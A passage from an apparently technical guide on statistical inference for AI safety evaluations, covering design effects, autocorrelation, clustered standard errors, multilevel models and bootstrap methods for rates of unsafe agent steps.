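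An effective sample of 480 steps would contain only about 10 unsafe ones, too few for the symmetric interval to be reliable. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative for proportions and need not be symmetric around the estimate. With the same 480 steps, it gives 1.1% to 3.7%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent yes/no scores is still only approximate, because the design effect corrects the variance and not the whole distribution. It recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each group has its own rate and the rates follow a beta distribution.

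### What the correction does to 95% intervals and p-values

If the design effect is D, the pooled 95% interval extends only 1.96/√D true standard errors on each side of the estimate. Its actual coverage is the probability that a normal variable falls within 1.96/√D standard deviations of its mean. A pooled test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of one minus that coverage.

| Design effect | Correct width ÷ pooled width | True coverage of a "95%" interval | False-positive rate of a "5%" test |
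|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 67% | 33% |
| 9 | 3.0 | 49% | 51% |
| 21 | 4.6 | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 22% | 78% |

At a design effect of 9, a pooled test rejects a true hypothesis about half the time. At a design effect of 21, the pooled interval misses the true rate about two-thirds of the time.

Earlier we tested whether the agent's true rate could be 2.3% and got p = 0.045, which seemed to rule it out. After the correction, the observed 2% is only 0.44 standard errors from 2.3% and p is about 0.66, so the data are compatible with a true rate of 2.3%.

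False positives also accumulate over many tests. If none of the associations in Schessl's 113 tests were real, a design effect of 4 would raise the expected number of significant results from about 6 to about 37. A stricter threshold can compensate. A pooled p-value must be below 0.0001 with a design effect of 4, or below about 0.000000004 with a design effect of 9, to be as convincing as a p-value of 0.05 that accounts for the dependence.

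*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this loss of coverage on real model answers to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Variants of the same template had an intraclass correlation of 0.74, so a test with 10 variants of each of 10 templates has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. The coverage formula predicts that a nominal 95% interval will contain the true score 52% of the time. In repeated draws of such tests, the interval contained the true score 54% of the time.

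### Correlations depend on both series

A monitor's developer may want to test whether its score goes together with the unsafe label. For a correlation, the design effect depends on the autocorrelation of both series. To see why, rescale the scores x and the labels y so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation r is then roughly the average of the products xₜyₜ, and we can treat these products as a series of their own. If the scores and labels are unrelated, the correlation between products h steps apart is the correlation for x at that lag times the correlation for y. Under AR(1), this is (φₓφᵧ)ʰ. The products therefore behave like a series whose lag-1 autocorrelation is φₓφᵧ, and the effective sample size is

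n(1 − φₓφᵧ)/(1 + φₓφᵧ).

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician Maurice Bartlett.

Schessl applies the effective-sample-size formula to the earlier worked example, in which r = 0.15 over 200 turns gave a pooled p of 0.034. The autocorrelation is 0.8 for the metric and 0.33 for the label. Their product is 0.264, so the 200 turns are worth 200 × 0.736/1.264, or about 116 independent turns. The test statistic falls from 2.13 to 1.62 and p rises to 0.11. The correlation is still 0.15, but it is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level.

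Using the formula for an average here would be a mistake. Applied to the metric alone, (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8) would reduce the 200 turns to 22 effective turns and give p of about 0.50. Bartlett's formula gives the same result if the label's autocorrelation is set to 1, and Schessl keeps it as a conservative bound. If the label has no autocorrelation, the product of the two autocorrelations is zero, and persistence in the metric does not harm the test, however strong it is. This exception is useful because smoothed and cumulative scores are very persistent by construction.

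The effective sample size can also exceed the number of turns. One of Schessl's metrics, a turn-to-turn change, had an autocorrelation of −0.39, and the label had an autocorrelation of 0.32. Their product is negative, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 14,614 for 11,395 turns.

Afyouni and colleagues show how many false positives the pooled test can produce. They correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. The recordings were unrelated, so about 6 correlations should have been significant at the 5% level. With the pooled test, 40 were. After a correction that uses the autocorrelation at many lags, 3 were still significant.

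Afyouni and colleagues also point out that Bartlett's formula assumes the two series are unrelated. This assumption suits a test of whether a correlation is zero, but not an interval around a correlation that is clearly not zero, because the variance then depends on the correlation itself and on how each series relates to later values of the other. They developed a longer formula for this case.

Bartlett's formula also ignores shared levels, the lasting differences between conversations, and this is a more serious omission for agent evaluations. In Schessl's study, one cumulative score had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label. Bartlett's formula reduces the 11,395 turns to an effective 6,260, which leaves that correlation overwhelmingly significant. But when Schessl resampled whole conversations, which accounts for the differences between them, p was 0.059. By our calculation,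 the same correlation in about 100 independent turns would give a similar p-value. Of the 65 associations in the study that had passed the pooled screen, all remained significant with Bartlett's formula alone, but only 35 did when whole conversations were resampled.

### Measured values for agents, code and judges

In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured design effects in seven collections of agent runs. Each run has one yes/no outcome, whether the agent completed its task, so the units are whole transcripts rather than steps.

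| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 |
| MiniWoB++ web tasks, small agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| MiniWoB++ web tasks, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 38 |
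| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |
| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 21 |

The 520 terminal sessions are worth only about 30 independent ones. They cover 13 tasks with 40 sessions each, and at an intraclass correlation of 0.43, the sessions for one task can never be worth more than 2.3 independent ones, however many are run. The limit for all 13 tasks is therefore about 30, which the collection has nearly reached. The larger code-repair collection has a higher intraclass correlation but a design effect of only 2.0, because it averages fewer than three runs per task. Since a design effect depends on the evaluation's design as much as on the agent's behaviour, evaluators should not reuse it for an evaluation with a different number of runs per task. The intraclass correlation of zero for the smallest collection is weak evidence of independence because it comes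 from only 21 runs.

These figures measure success, not safety, and unsafe acts could cluster by task more or less strongly than failures do. The table also pools different agents that attempted the same tasks, so the correlations may differ from those for repeated runs of one agent. Still, effective sample sizes can be too small to support any useful claim. When Gan and colleagues used the design effect to correct a guarantee about a judge model's error rate, they could no longer certify anything at an error limit of 10%.

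Zhou and colleagues found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744, for repeated attempts by a single model on programming problems. For five runs, Kish's formula gives √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99 as the factor by which a pooled interval should be widened to describe new problems. The ratio they measured by resampling was 2.05. Unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of the median model's score by a factor of at most 1.34 (1/0.744) and narrow its interval by at most 14%. The main reason is that about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more at more random settings.

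Repeating problems can still be a good use of money, because writing and checking a new problem may cost far more than running the model again. In this study, a second run per problem became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Running each problem two or three times also makes it possible to estimate the intraclass correlation, which Zhou and colleagues point out can't be done with one run per problem.

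Repeating a judge model's verdicts adds even less information. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item and under three prompts. They calculated the intraclass correlation separately for right and wrong answers, so that the real difference between the two groups would not inflate it. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Over both halves, the median standard error calculated as if the ten verdicts were independent was about 2.7 times too small.

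More verdicts would barely have helped. For the most correlated judge under the benchmark's own prompt, the fitted model predicts that going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the effective sample size from 1.116 to 1.123, and that no number of verdicts would raise it above 1.130. If a judge misreads a step, it will probably misread it again. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so the exact values may not hold for the strongest current models, but the correlation had no apparent relation to model size. An evaluator who wants a more reliable label for an unsafe step should probably get a verdict from a different judge or a person rather than ten more from the same judge.

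All of these studies estimated the dependence and the precision from the same data. Qiu ran a harder test of whether an estimate from one set of problems can predict the precision of an evaluation on others. For GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems from 100 templates gave a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws, and 10 variants from each of 10 templates gave 9.2. On held-out questions, the second design's standard deviation was 3.52 times the first's, close to the ratio of 3.49 predicted from a pilot with 15 other questions. The corresponding ratio of variances is about 12.

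The agreement depended on accounting for the limited supply of templates. Kish's formula alone assumes an unlimited supply and predicts √7.7, or 2.77, which is about a fifth too low. The 100-template test used a large part of the available templates without repeating any, so it was more precise than the formula predicts, and the concentrated test looked worse by comparison. Qiu still recommends widening intervals on the concentrated test by a factor of 2.77 rather than 3.49, because the usual standard error also assumes an unlimited supply. Widening intervals this way raised their coverage for the average score to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests.

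Clustering can also be mild. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories, the pilot intraclass correlation within a repository was only 0.037. Drawing 40 repairs from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation by 25%, compared with the 27% predicted using the sampling plan.

### Where the correction fails

The formula for persistence uses only the lag-1 autocorrelation, which may not describe the dependence at longer lags. Schessl simulated two kinds of label, both with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9. At lag 50, the autocorrelation was 0.005 when each label depended only on the previous one and 0.37 when a hidden series determined the label. The formula gives both the same design effect, although distant steps add much less independent information in the second case.

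One can estimate the autocorrelation at every lag and put the estimates into the general formula, but those at long lags are noisy because few pairs of steps lie that far apart. In *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, the formula for the variance of a correlation could give a negative value, which is impossible. The test then used 1/n, the value without autocorrelation. This convention is common, but it can remove the correction when the estimates are too noisy to trust.

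Estimates of φ from short transcripts are biased downward, and the formula magnifies this bias even when the AR(1) model is right. Using the average estimates from Schessl's simulations instead of the true φ lowers the calculated design effect from 3 to 2.4 when the true φ is 0.5, from 19 to 6.8 when it is 0.9, and from 39 to 8 when it is 0.95. In finite transcripts the true design effects are somewhat smaller than 19 and 39, but the gap is still large. In the same simulations, tests that relied on the formula alone rejected a true hypothesis up to 52% of the time.

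Intraclass correlations are also hard to estimate, because information about how tasks differ depends on the number of tasks, not the number of steps. Qiu repeated the GSM-Symbolic prediction with pilots of different sizes. 90% of the errors in the predicted ratio lay between −38% and +20% with 6 source questions, and between −11% and +16% with 15.

Using the average transcript length as m in Kish's formula understates the design effect when lengths vary widely. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average group size, which is reasonable when the sizes are similar. But the number of pairs of steps within a transcript grows with the square of its length. For the average over all steps, the right m is therefore the sum of the squared lengths divided by the total number of steps, which is the size-weighted mean that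 Gan and colleagues use. Suppose 90 transcripts have 20 steps each and 10 have 320. With ρ = 0.1, the ordinary average of 50 steps gives a design effect of 5.9, while the size-weighted mean of 212 steps gives 22. Agents that get stuck often produce a few very long transcripts like these.

Giving every transcript equal weight would stop the long ones from dominating, but the estimate would then be the average share of unsafe steps per transcript instead of the share of all steps that are unsafe. The two can differ a lot if agents misbehave more in long runs. The choice should depend on the question the evaluation is meant to answer, not on which estimate has the smaller error.

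Kish's formula can fit well even when it is based on the wrong groups. Qiu treated combinations of subject and difficulty in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, as if they were sources like templates. When each test drew all its problems from 12 of 35 combinations, the formula predicted the extra variation fairly well. But that variation came from changing the mix of combinations between tests. When Qiu fixed the mix, the pooled interval had 99% coverage and needed no correction. In a safety evaluation, differences between, say, coding tasks and email tasks belong in the design effect only if another round of the evaluation could have a different mix of the two.

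All the formulas so far are for averages or correlations, and other statistics may need their own. Qiu also studied pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. Widening the confidence intervals in the way that had worked for the average score raised coverage to only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu suggests two possible causes. A few variants per template may give a poor estimate of how much such a statistic differs between templates, and the simple formula may leave out features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16. The pilot estimates of the intraclass correlation were indeed unstable, ranging from 0.00 to 0.61. A safety evaluator faces a similar problem when estimating the chance that at least one of 16 attempts to misuse a model succeeds.

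The share of transcripts with at least one unsafe step also depends on the steps in a non-linear way, but it is easier to handle because it is the average of one yes/no outcome per transcript. Kish's formula therefore applies with the transcript as the unit, though the design effect of 21 for steps does not carry over. With five runs per task and outcomes as strongly correlated within tasks as the programming results of Zhou's median model, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4.0. The 200 transcripts in the running example would then be worth about 50 independent ones.

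## Standard errors that count transcripts or tasks instead of steps

All the corrections so far use an estimate of the dependence, such as a lag-1 autocorrelation or an intraclass correlation. These estimates are often poor, and each formula assumes a particular pattern of dependence. The cluster-robust standard error needs no such estimate and allows any pattern of dependence among steps in the same cluster, as long as different clusters are independent. The evaluator decides whether a cluster is a transcript, a task or something larger.

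### The calculation by hand

Take four transcripts of five steps, each from a different task, with 5, 0, 0 and 1 flagged steps. The overall rate is 6/20, or 0.3. The pooled standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/19), or 0.105. (Dividing by 19 instead of 20 is the usual small-sample adjustment.)

The clustered calculation starts from the residuals, which are the scores minus the overall rate. A flagged step has a residual of 0.7 and an unflagged one −0.3.

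1. Add the residuals within each transcript. The sums are 3.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −0.5.
2. Square the sums, which gives 12.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.25.
3. Add the squares, which gives 17.
4. Divide by the square of the number of steps, 400, which gives 0.0425.
5. Multiply by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. Here that is 4/3, and the result is 0.0567.

The square root is 0.238, which is 2.3 times the pooled standard error.

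Squaring the sum of a transcript's residuals produces the square of each residual and the product of every pair. The products estimate the covariances that the pooled formula sets to zero. The method leaves out products of residuals from different transcripts, so it still assumes that steps in different transcripts are independent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the residuals of the whole table always add up to zero, and putting all 20 steps in one cluster would give a standard error of zero.

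When all transcripts have the same length, an evaluator can replace each one with its share of flagged steps and compute the ordinary standard error of the mean. The four transcripts have shares of 1, 0, 0 and 0.2, so the evaluator analyses four observations instead of 20, and the standard error is also 0.238.

Miller writes the clustered standard error as a correction to the pooled one:

SE = √(pooled SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

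where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores in the same cluster. In the example, the pairs contribute 12.8/400, or 0.032, and the standard error is 0.207. It is smaller than 0.238 because the formula omits the factor G/(G − 1), which hardly matters with hundreds of clusters.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the pooled one (1.34 points against 0.44). The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten versions, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, which averages about three questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2.

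### Transcripts, tasks, repositories or users

Evaluation data usually have several levels at which standard errors could be clustered. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated attempts nested within items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses scenarios, instances and samples as its levels, and separates the noise of repeated execution from differences between tasks.

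The choice can change the standard error a great deal. The table shows the standard error of the 2% rate in the running example, in percentage points, for three ways the 200 flags could be distributed.

| Where the 200 flags fall | Pooled | Clustered by transcript | Clustered by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in every transcript | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Four transcripts unsafe throughout, from four tasks | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
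| Four transcripts unsafe throughout, from one task | 0.14 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

The pooled standard error is the same in every row because it depends only on the number of flags. In the last row, all the flags come from one task, which clustering by task accounts for and clustering by transcript does not. In the middle row, where runs of the same task do not resemble each other, the two kinds of clustering give almost the same standard error.

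Tasks can resemble each other too. Ten bug fixes in one code repository share a test suite and documentation, and ten phishing scenarios may all be variants of one template. In conversations with real people, the natural cluster is often the user. *LearnLM* (2024) evaluated AI tutors by having each participant play a learner several times with each system and each expert assess each system several times. It used multilevel regressions to avoid treating these repeated measurements as independent. Participants and experts are not nested within each other, so clustering by one would not have accounted for repeated measurements from the other.

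### Clustering at the highest sampled level

The usual argument for a high level has four premises.

1. The evaluation is meant to support a claim about tasks beyond those in the test.
2. The evaluators drew the sample in stages, for example repositories first, then tasks from each repository, then runs of each task. A fresh evaluation would draw different repositories.
3. Scores from the same repository may be correlated, but scores from different repositories are independent.
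4. A clustered standard error keeps the covariances within clusters and drops those between clusters.

Clustering by repository keeps every covariance within a task or a transcript, as well as the covariances between tasks in the same repository, which clustering by task would drop. The evaluator should therefore cluster at the highest level at which sampling took place. In a 2015 survey, the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller reported a similar consensus in favor of using bigger clusters until there are too few of them.

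The main objection is that the first premise fails when we care only about the benchmark's fixed list of tasks. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) go further in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, pointing out that the scores on a fixed benchmark are not random at all once all outcomes are known. To allow for the randomness of new runs, we can measure each run against the average of its own task, which removes the differences between tasks. In the last row of the table, this gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the fixed 40 tasks, compared with 2.0 for new tasks.

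Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the right level of clustering depends on how researchers sampled units from a finite population and how they assigned treatments to them. Correlation within groups does not by itself justify clustering, because a simple random sample of units needs no clustering even if units from the same group are alike.

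In Qiu's results on SWE-bench Verified, the pooled 95% interval had 95% coverage when each evaluation used 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500, even though tasks from the same repository were slightly correlated. Coverage fell to 83% when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Only the sampling differed, since the correlation within repositories is a property of the benchmark.

Clustering standard errors unnecessarily makes confidence intervals too wide. In an earlier version of their paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of ten million units in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half. They drew a random 1% of the units 10,000 times. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95.0% of the time. The clustered intervals always contained it, but they were about seven times as wide.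 If the 100 groups had themselves been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered errors would have been correct.

The sample looks the same whether or not the population contains further groups. Econometricians have developed tests for the level of clustering, as in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023). But if Abadie and colleagues are right, an evaluator cannot determine by testing the sample alone whether the claim extends to repositories outside it.

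In a middle case, the sample contains a large part of the population. If it contains a share q of all clusters, the variance from sampling clusters is multiplied by 1 − q. Suppose the institute drew its 40 tasks from a list of 80 and cares only about that list. With the variance shares assumed earlier, the contribution of tasks to the design effect falls from 12.5 to about 6.3, and the interval narrows from 0.75%–3.25%, which assumes an unlimited supply of tasks, to 0.95%–3.05%.

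This factor can reverse the usual ranking of sampling designs. Only ten repositories in SWE-bench Verified have at least five tasks. Qiu found that five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly more precise score than 40 tasks drawn at random, because the sample included eight of the ten eligible repositories.

How a treatment is assigned can make clustering necessary even on a fixed benchmark. Suppose an institute tests a new safeguard by running the agent with it on 20 tasks and without it on the other 20. A different split of the tasks could have given a different estimate of the safeguard's effect. Under the rule that Abadie and colleagues give for treatments assigned to whole groups, the standard error of the difference must be clustered by task, even if the institute wants to draw conclusions only about these 40 tasks.

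We think most safety evaluations should cluster at least by task, because an approved model will also be used on tasks that were not in the test. Whether to cluster at a higher level, such as domain, depends on what would change if the evaluation were repeated. An institute that always tests coding, email and web browsing should treat these as fixed categories and cluster by task within each one. If it instead picked three domains out of dozens, it should cluster by domain, although this leaves it with only three clusters.

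The second premise, that tasks or repositories are drawn at random, rarely holds. The 12 repositories in SWE-bench, for example, are not a random sample of the world's software. A clustered standard error describes how much the result would vary between random samples of repositories, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice. In Qiu's experiments, choosing repositories with equal probability made the average score 3 to 4 percentage points too low, since large repositories then counted for less than they do in the full benchmark.

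### Few clusters and unequal clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate whose precision depends on the number of clusters, G. With few clusters, it is too small on average, because the residuals are measured from an overall rate estimated from the same clusters, which makes them too small. Multiplying the estimated variance by G/(G − 1) corrects this bias when the clusters have equal sizes. The standard error also varies from sample to sample, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, usually taken from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

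The table shows the coverage of a nominal 95% interval that uses neither correction, assuming equal-sized clusters with normally distributed averages.

| Clusters | Coverage without corrections | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 3.18 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 40 | 94% | 2.02 |
| 200 | 95% | 1.97 |

For the four transcripts in the hand calculation, the corrected interval is 0.3 ± 0.76, which includes every possible rate. The 20 steps therefore provide almost no information about the agent's rate in general, although the pooled interval of about 0.09 to 0.51 seems informative.

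The problem is worse when unsafe behaviour is rare, because the cluster averages are then far from normally distributed. Suppose 3% of tasks provoke unsafe acts and the rest never do. About 30% of evaluations with 40 tasks would include none of the risky tasks. The estimated rate and its standard error would then both be zero, and multiplying the standard error by a larger number would not widen the confidence interval.

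Clusters of unequal size reduce the information further. If differences between transcripts cause most of the variance, the 100 transcripts in the earlier example (90 with 20 steps and 10 with 320) carry about as much information as 24 of equal length. This effective number is the square of the total number of steps divided by the sum of the squared transcript lengths. In Schessl's corpus of chatbot conversations, where one of four users supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs, the same formula gives an effective number of about 1.5 users. Clustering by user is the natural choice there, but it cannot produce a useful interval.

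A simple check is to leave out one cluster at a time and recalculate the rate. For the four transcripts, leaving out the first lowers the rate from 30% to 7%, while leaving out any other raises it to between 33% and 40%. This procedure, called the jackknife, also gives a standard error, again 0.238 here. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), by the econometricians MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, develops such checks for regressions.

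Qiu, citing the same researchers' guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) among other work, names two further remedies for a small number of clusters. One is CR2, a correction that enlarges each cluster's contribution according to its influence on the estimate. For an average, CR2 squares the sum of each cluster's residuals and divides the result by one minus that cluster's share of the steps. With G clusters of equal size, this multiplies each squared sum by G/(G − 1). For a user with 79.1% of the turns, it multiplies the squared sum by 4.8.

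The wild cluster bootstrap tests a hypothesis by simulation. The analyst calculates residuals as if the hypothesis were true, then randomly keeps or flips the signs of all the residuals in each cluster together and recomputes the test statistic. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as extreme as the real one. With four clusters there are only 16 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme statistic, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125.

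All of these methods estimate variation between clusters only from the clusters in the sample. With a single repository, they cannot estimate it, and the clustered standard error is zero. Qiu instead estimates the intraclass correlation from other systems' published results on the same benchmark and uses it to widen the pooled intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, the widened intervals had 94% to 95% coverage, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as those from ten. The method assumes that the new system is typical, but the correlation varied about tenfold among the 129 submissions in the study.

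*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested clustered standard errors on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, in which each group of questions had its own success rate. In small evaluations, both the pooled and the clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at all sizes.

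That comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering, because the clustered intervals used Miller's formula without the factor G/(G − 1), and they used the normal multiplier instead of the t value. The Bayesian model also assumed exactly the distributions that had generated the data, which guarantees correct coverage on average. In the paper's other simulations, where the assumed distributions did not match the true ones, Bayesian coverage was generally at least as high as that of the usual intervals. The warning about small evaluations still applies, but the size of the Bayesian advantage in practice is less certain.

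### A single long transcript

Sometimes there is only one transcript, such as the log of an agent that has worked in a company for a month. Clustering by transcript is then impossible. The economists Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed an alternative in 1987, which keeps the covariances between nearby steps and drops those between distant ones. For T steps, it estimates the variance of the average as

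(1/T) × [c₀ + 2 Σ (1 − h/(L + 1)) cₕ], summing over h = 1, …, L,

where cₕ is the estimated covariance between scores h steps apart, c₀ is the variance of the scores, and L is the largest lag included. The weights decline steadily with distance, which keeps the result from becoming negative.

The analyst has to choose L. Suppose the scores follow an AR(1) model with φ = 0.6, so the true design effect in a long transcript is 4. With L = 5, the formula gives about 2.8, which makes the standard error 16% too small. With L = 20, it gives 3.6, which makes the standard error 5% too small. These figures assume perfect estimates of the covariances. In a real transcript, the estimates at long lags are noisy and biased downward, so increasing L eventually makes the standard error less accurate.

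Newey-West standard errors suit questions about the run that was logged, such as whether the agent's unsafe rate in this deployment is above 1%. They can't be used to predict another run, because one log contains no information about how risk varies between runs. With many transcripts, clustering is better because it also accounts for that variation.

### Multilevel models

A multilevel model describes the dependence explicitly, while a clustered standard error only allows for it. In the running example, such a model could set the log-odds of a flag (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) equal to an overall level plus one effect for the task and another for the transcript. The task effects follow one distribution and the transcript effects another, and the model estimates the spread of each from the data.

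The model then estimates each task's rate by combining that task's results with those of all the others, a method called partial pooling. Suppose an agent fails all five runs of one task but only 20% of runs overall. If runs of the same task have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, a simple linear version gives the task's own results a weight of 0.83 and estimates its failure rate as 87% instead of 100%. With a single failed run, the weight would be 0.5 and the estimate 60%.

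Luettgau and colleagues recommend such Bayesian models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, unequal numbers of runs or more than two levels. They acknowledge that these models take more work, because the analyst must choose prior distributions and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software fits these models to logs from Inspect, an evaluation framework.

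They also argue that conventional tests are overconfident because averaging over repeated runs discards the variation between them. This is wrong for the overall rate if every task has the same number of runs, because the task averages still contain the noise of those runs and their ordinary standard error includes it. Averaging does make it impossible to tell how much of the uncertainty comes from runs and how much from tasks.

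*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared Bayesian multilevel models with three simpler methods, including resampling whole clusters. On an agentic benchmark, the multilevel estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This counts in favour of the multilevel models, though partial pooling tends to stabilise estimates whether or not they are right.

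A multilevel model can also be wrong about the dependence. The version above treats steps as independent given the task and transcript effects, so it has no term for persistence from one step to the next. With few tasks, the prior for the spread between tasks can strongly affect the width of the interval. We would use a clustered standard error for the headline rate when there are at least a few dozen clusters of similar size. A multilevel model is more attractive with fewer clusters, when the levels cross as they did in *LearnLM*, or when the evaluator wants an estimate for each task.

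### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Many evaluations compare the safety of two models. If both models attempt the same tasks, it is best to subtract their scores task by task and calculate the standard error from those differences. Tasks that tend to elicit unsafe behavior from both models then add little noise to the comparison.

Suppose a second model attempts the four tasks from the hand calculation and has 4, 0, 0 and 0 flagged steps. Its rate is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the first model. If we treat the two rates as independent, their difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.31. The differences by task are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, and their mean has a standard error of only 0.058. Even so, p is 0.18 with four tasks, so the evidence of a real difference is weak.

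Miller gives the general relation as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance. If the tasks themselves come in groups, the evaluator applies the clustered formula to the differences.

When two agents attempt the same task, their runs diverge. Step 7 may be a file search in one run and an email in the other, so pairing the runs step by step makes no sense. For each task, the evaluator should instead average each model's scores over all its runs and then subtract one average from the other.

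Pairing also affects whether to add more runs or new tasks. In the running example, differences between tasks account for 60% of the variance of a model's rate. If a second model has the same variances and the same tasks raise its risk by the same amounts, this part cancels, and the standard error of the difference falls from 0.90 to 0.57 percentage points. More runs of the same tasks would reduce the remaining noise, which arises between and within runs. For estimating a single model's rate, new tasks would help more than repeated runs.

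The dispute about fixed benchmarks also becomes much less important. In the framework of Abadie and colleagues, sampling clusters adds nothing to the variance if the effect is the same in every cluster. Here the clusters are tasks and the effect is the difference in safety between two models, so the choice of tasks matters only to the extent that this difference varies between tasks, for example if one model is safer with code but more dangerous with email.

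Readers often compare models by checking whether their error bars overlap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against this and recommends intervals for the differences between models. But in the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual paired intervals for these differences had too little coverage in small evaluations, while a paired Bayesian method did well. Arawjo found that this Bayesian method performs worse beyond about 125 items.

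A leaderboard compares many pairs of systems, which raises the chance of declaring a false difference. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. The systems had equal ability, so a declared difference between any of the 28 pairs was false. Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Clustering by repository, with Holm's adjustment for multiple comparisons, reduced this to 3.5%.

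Ameur and colleagues also suggest publishing a range of possible ranks for each system instead of a single order. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are demonstrably better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are demonstrably worse. If none of eight systems were demonstrably better than another, each would have a range of 1 to 8. In the simulation, these ranges included every system's true rank 81.3% of the time with the pooled analysis and 96.5% of the time with clustering.

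## The bootstrap with blocks, whole transcripts and tasks

A clustered standard error needs a formula for the statistic. Averages have a simple one, but an evaluator may want an interval for a median, for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, or for a parameter of a fitted curve. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the formula with simulation. The evaluator draws n observations at random from the n in the data, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator recalculates the statistic on this resample, then repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the range of their middle 95% is a 95% confidence interval, called the percentile interval.

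The bootstrap works if the resamples differ from the data in the way the data differ from the population. Suppose the institute in the running example resamples its 10,000 steps one at a time. Each draw has a 2% chance of being a flagged step, regardless of the previous draw, so the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, the same as the pooled value. *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis* (Politis, 2003) explains that drawing single observations scrambles their order and so removes every covariance between them. Collecting more data does not fix this. The bootstrap therefore accounts for dependence only if the evaluator resamples the right unit.

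### Blocks of consecutive steps

Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, proposed resampling stretches of consecutive observations from a single long series. This method, known as the moving-block bootstrap, has four steps.

1. Choose a block length ℓ. A run of n steps contains n − ℓ + 1 overlapping blocks, which start at step 1, step 2 and so on.
2. Draw about n/ℓ of these blocks at random, with replacement.
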